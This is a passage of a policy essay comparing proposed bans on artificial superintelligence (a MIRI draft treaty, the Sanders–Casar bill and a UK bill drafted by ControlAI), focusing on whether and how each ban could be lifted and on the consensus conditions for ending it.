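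Members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, then drafted a possible treaty for such a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, with the reasons for each.

Two legislatures have since received bills. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled one on 23 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI in the United Kingdom the same month.

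| Proposal | If nobody acts | Who may lift it, and how | Evidence required | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Ban stands | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Ban stands | The US and China, if both agree | None in the articles on revision | Limits on general-purpose AI and chips |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Ban stands | Congress, by ordinary law | None named | No development of superintelligence |
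| Sanders–Casar pause | Pause stands | A new federal agency, once ready | Safety rules and model reviews in place | No advanced development |
| UK bill | Ban stands | Parliament, by ordinary law | None named | Automated AI research becomes a crime |

All five bans would stay in force unless someone acted to lift them. That is the better default for people who think, on present evidence, that superintelligence would probably be disastrous, as most supporters of these proposals do. Someone who shared Bostrom's view of the benefits would have more reason to want an end date.

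### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty with no end date, but they intend it to last only until people can develop superintelligence safely. They argue against a short fixed term because nobody knows how hard it will be to make such a system reliably do what people want. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, whereas leaders can end an open-ended halt early if the problem turns out easier than expected.

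The ban could end early only if an Executive Council amended the treaty by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China. Other treaty members could recommend changes, but the council would not have to adopt them. If each of the two countries had a 70% chance of agreeing to a warranted repeal, independently of the other, both would agree 49% of the time. The council may also grow, and with five such members the chance would fall to 17%.

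Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits. They also suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers might first need a several-year record of solving problems in controlling AI and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. World leaders could add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power.

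These conditions appear in the discussion but not in the articles on revision and duration, so the council could refuse to lift the ban after all of them had been met, or lift it before any had. The council would hold a review conference every three years to assess whether the treaty was achieving its purposes, not whether the world still needed it.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is more flexible about details than about the main prohibition, which has no sunset clause. A technical body could change the limits on how much computation developers may use to train a model, unless a council member vetoed the change. In an emergency, the body's director could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

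A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would not regain the choice to build superintelligence. During those months it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could impose sanctions, sabotage the work or, as a last resort, attack the facilities. Scher and colleagues write that these terms go further than the withdrawal provisions they could readily find in earlier treaties. There is a good reason for such strict terms, since one state's departure could endanger everyone, but they would leave successors in most countries unable to change the treaty or usefully leave it.

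The treaty would prohibit the largest training runs and restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of training outside monitored facilities. It would still allow work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis, and people could keep using existing AI systems under monitoring. Safety research is not listed as restricted, although a safety technique that also made models much more capable might fall under the restriction on training methods.

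Researchers would therefore spend the halt studying fairly weak systems to try to predict the behavior of much stronger ones. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without restrictions, better algorithms would let developers reach superintelligence with less and less computing power. If they are right, some of the research that would make the ban unnecessary would also make it unenforceable.

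Bostrom reads the open-ended treaty proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI as temporary too. He notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity build superintelligence safely. If that required heritable genome editing, a moratorium on such editing could delay the end of the ban on superintelligence. People who draft one ban seldom consider how other bans may affect the conditions for lifting it.

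### The American and British bills

The Sanders–Casar bill combines a temporary pause with a ban that its sponsors call permanent. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders used the word "permanently" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* on 3 September. Sanders asked for an immediate pause and a permanent ban in a post that day, quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

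According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, the pause on advanced AI development would end once a new federal agency was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary gives no end date for the ban on superintelligence and no procedure for lifting it. The agency would enforce that ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that anyone built.

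The pause could last longer than it needs to if a later Congress refused to fund the agency, much as the American moratorium on fetal research returned when its ethics board lapsed. Congress could also repeal the ban, because calling an ordinary statute permanent doesn't make it legally harder to undo.

Sanders used a different kind of condition in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a Senate bill from March. The text from his office would ban building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress had enacted certain laws, including one to ensure that the government reviews AI products before their release. Legislators would know what they had to do to lift the ban, though courts might have to decide whether a new law was strong enough to "ensure" the review.

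How a bill defines superintelligence can matter as much as whether it has a lifting clause. In his post, Sanders described a mind smarter than any human that could operate "beyond our control". A ban limited to such systems would stop applying to a system once people had learned to control it, even without a lifting clause. But Sanders and Casar define superintelligence more broadly in their summary, to include any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks, so such a system would still be illegal even if people could fully control it.

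That definition might soon apply to a product on sale. Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If courts read the definition literally, the permanent part of the bill could cover much of what its sponsors meant only to pause.

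The British bill goes further in excluding evidence of safety. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft on which Sobel's bill is based, defines superintelligence as an AI system able to seriously damage national security by disabling or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. A system with this ability meets the definition even if it would never use it. A developer could not plead that the work was meant to be beneficial, and precautions for managing a superintelligence, rather than preventing one, would not count in the developer's favour.

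The draft has no expiry date and no procedure for lifting the ban. It provides for many reviews, but none of whether Britain should still ban superintelligence. Ministers would have to reassess the precautions they require of developers at least every six months, and review their emergency plans and their register of computing suppliers every year. An emergency order to a company would expire after six months unless the minister reviewed it and gave Parliament reasons for renewing it.

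ControlAI's draft would also require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. It lists what the agreement should include, such as inspections and a way for more states to join, but does not mention duration, review or termination. A later British parliament could repeal the domestic ban by a simple majority but might be unable to end the international ban that an earlier government had helped create.

The draft would also make it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to try to have AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with little human direction. This would cover research on testing and correcting AI systems as well as on making them more powerful. Some AI companies hope to solve their safety problems by automating safety research. Scher and colleagues consider that an irresponsible gamble, because the systems doing the research might themselves be unsafe. If the companies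 are right, the draft would prohibit the quickest way to gather evidence for lifting the ban.

### Supporters and critics

Some supporters of the American bill have given reasons that fit a moratorium better than a permanent ban. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Someone who believes this has a strong reason to avoid release now, but also a reason to want later generations to find out which it would be.

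A politician may still have good reasons to ask for a permanent ban. Voters understand it more easily than a ban with conditions, and companies may stop investing in a technology they never expect to sell. If they expected the ban to end in five years, they might instead spend that time preparing to enter the market first. These benefits depend on people believing that the ban will last, so making it easy to lift would weaken them.

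Many critics object to these bans even if they can be lifted. Some argue that an American ban would let China take the lead. Sanders answered that the two countries would have to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could stop alone for only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. On that estimate, a national ban without an international agreement would restrict successors at home but not prevent release elsewhere.

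Other critics emphasise what people would lose without the technology. Bostrom's models count deaths from age and illness, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he also argues that superintelligence could reduce other risks to humanity's survival, so a world without it would not be safe either. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up valuable uses of AI, impose costs on industry and create powers that an authoritarian government might abuse. They consider the alternative, a race to build superintelligence, worse when all these risks are taken together.

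Neither bill seems likely to pass soon. The American one has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI. The British government will not support Sobel's bill, though it may consider narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Commons is due to debate the bill on 13 November 2026, but bills from individual members rarely become law (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

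Sobel hopes his bill will force the government to confront the danger, and he wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. If the bill serves mainly as a model for other governments, its lack of a provision for lifting the ban could matter even if Parliament rejects it.

### Whether "broad scientific consensus" could ever arrive

A condition that nobody can meet makes a ban permanent in practice. The Statement on Superintelligence raises this worry because it does not define consensus or name anyone to judge whether it exists. It also calls for the prohibition to stay in place until its two conditions are met, but does not commit anyone to lifting it afterwards.

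AI researchers are currently far from a consensus that superintelligence would be safe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked about AI that could outperform people at every task, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. If lifting the ban required nine in ten experts to consider the risk negligible, just over a tenth of them could keep it in place. The choice of experts would also matter, because a long ban would change who stayed in the field.

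A stricter reading of "safely and controllably" would be impossible to satisfy in advance, because nobody can observe a superintelligence behaving safely until somebody has built one. Before then, scientists could base their agreement only on theory and experiments with weaker systems, and anyone who wanted to keep the ban could always say that a superintelligence might behave differently.

But scientists sometimes agree to resume dangerous work before they are certain it is safe. They did so at Asilomar, where they had a specific question to answer about laboratory containment. The expert panels on dumping radioactive waste at sea had less influence because many governments opposed dumping for reasons the panels could not address. The condition may therefore be achievable if the people enforcing it are really waiting for evidence.

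A vague condition can also make a ban too easy to lift. A government that wanted to build superintelligence could appoint a friendly panel and announce a consensus. Supporters of the ban would find it hard to prove that the condition had not been met, because nobody had written down what would meet it. A vague condition leaves the decision to whoever interprets it, which might be a cautious treaty council or a reckless president.

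Requiring public support makes the ban harder to lift. Suppose that each of the statement's two conditions would be met 70% of the time if the technology were good and 10% of the time if it were bad, independently of the other. With a harm of 300, adding the second condition lowers the ban's value from 50 to 39. With a harm of 3,000, adding it raises the value from −4 to 33, so someone who fears a catastrophe has good reason to want both conditions.

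This calculation assumes that public opinion is evidence about safety beyond what experts provide. If the public followed the experts, the second condition would add almost nothing. If public opinion were unrelated to safety, the condition would block safe and unsafe releases alike. Consent may be the better argument for the condition, since everyone would bear the risk of a launch. A referendum or a vote in parliament could measure consent more clearly than an undefined "buy-in".

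Drafters could leave a ban in force until someone lifts it and still make the conditions for lifting it more definite. For instance, the law could protect safety research and require a named panel to report every five years on set questions, with the legislature then having to vote on the panel's findings. If the compulsory vote reduced successors' chance of failing to act from 30% to 10%, the standing ban in the worked example would be worth 72 instead of 56, provided that successors still chose correctly. If they might not, each vote would be another chance to lift the ban by mistake, so drafters might want to require a two-thirds majority for the most dangerous technologies.
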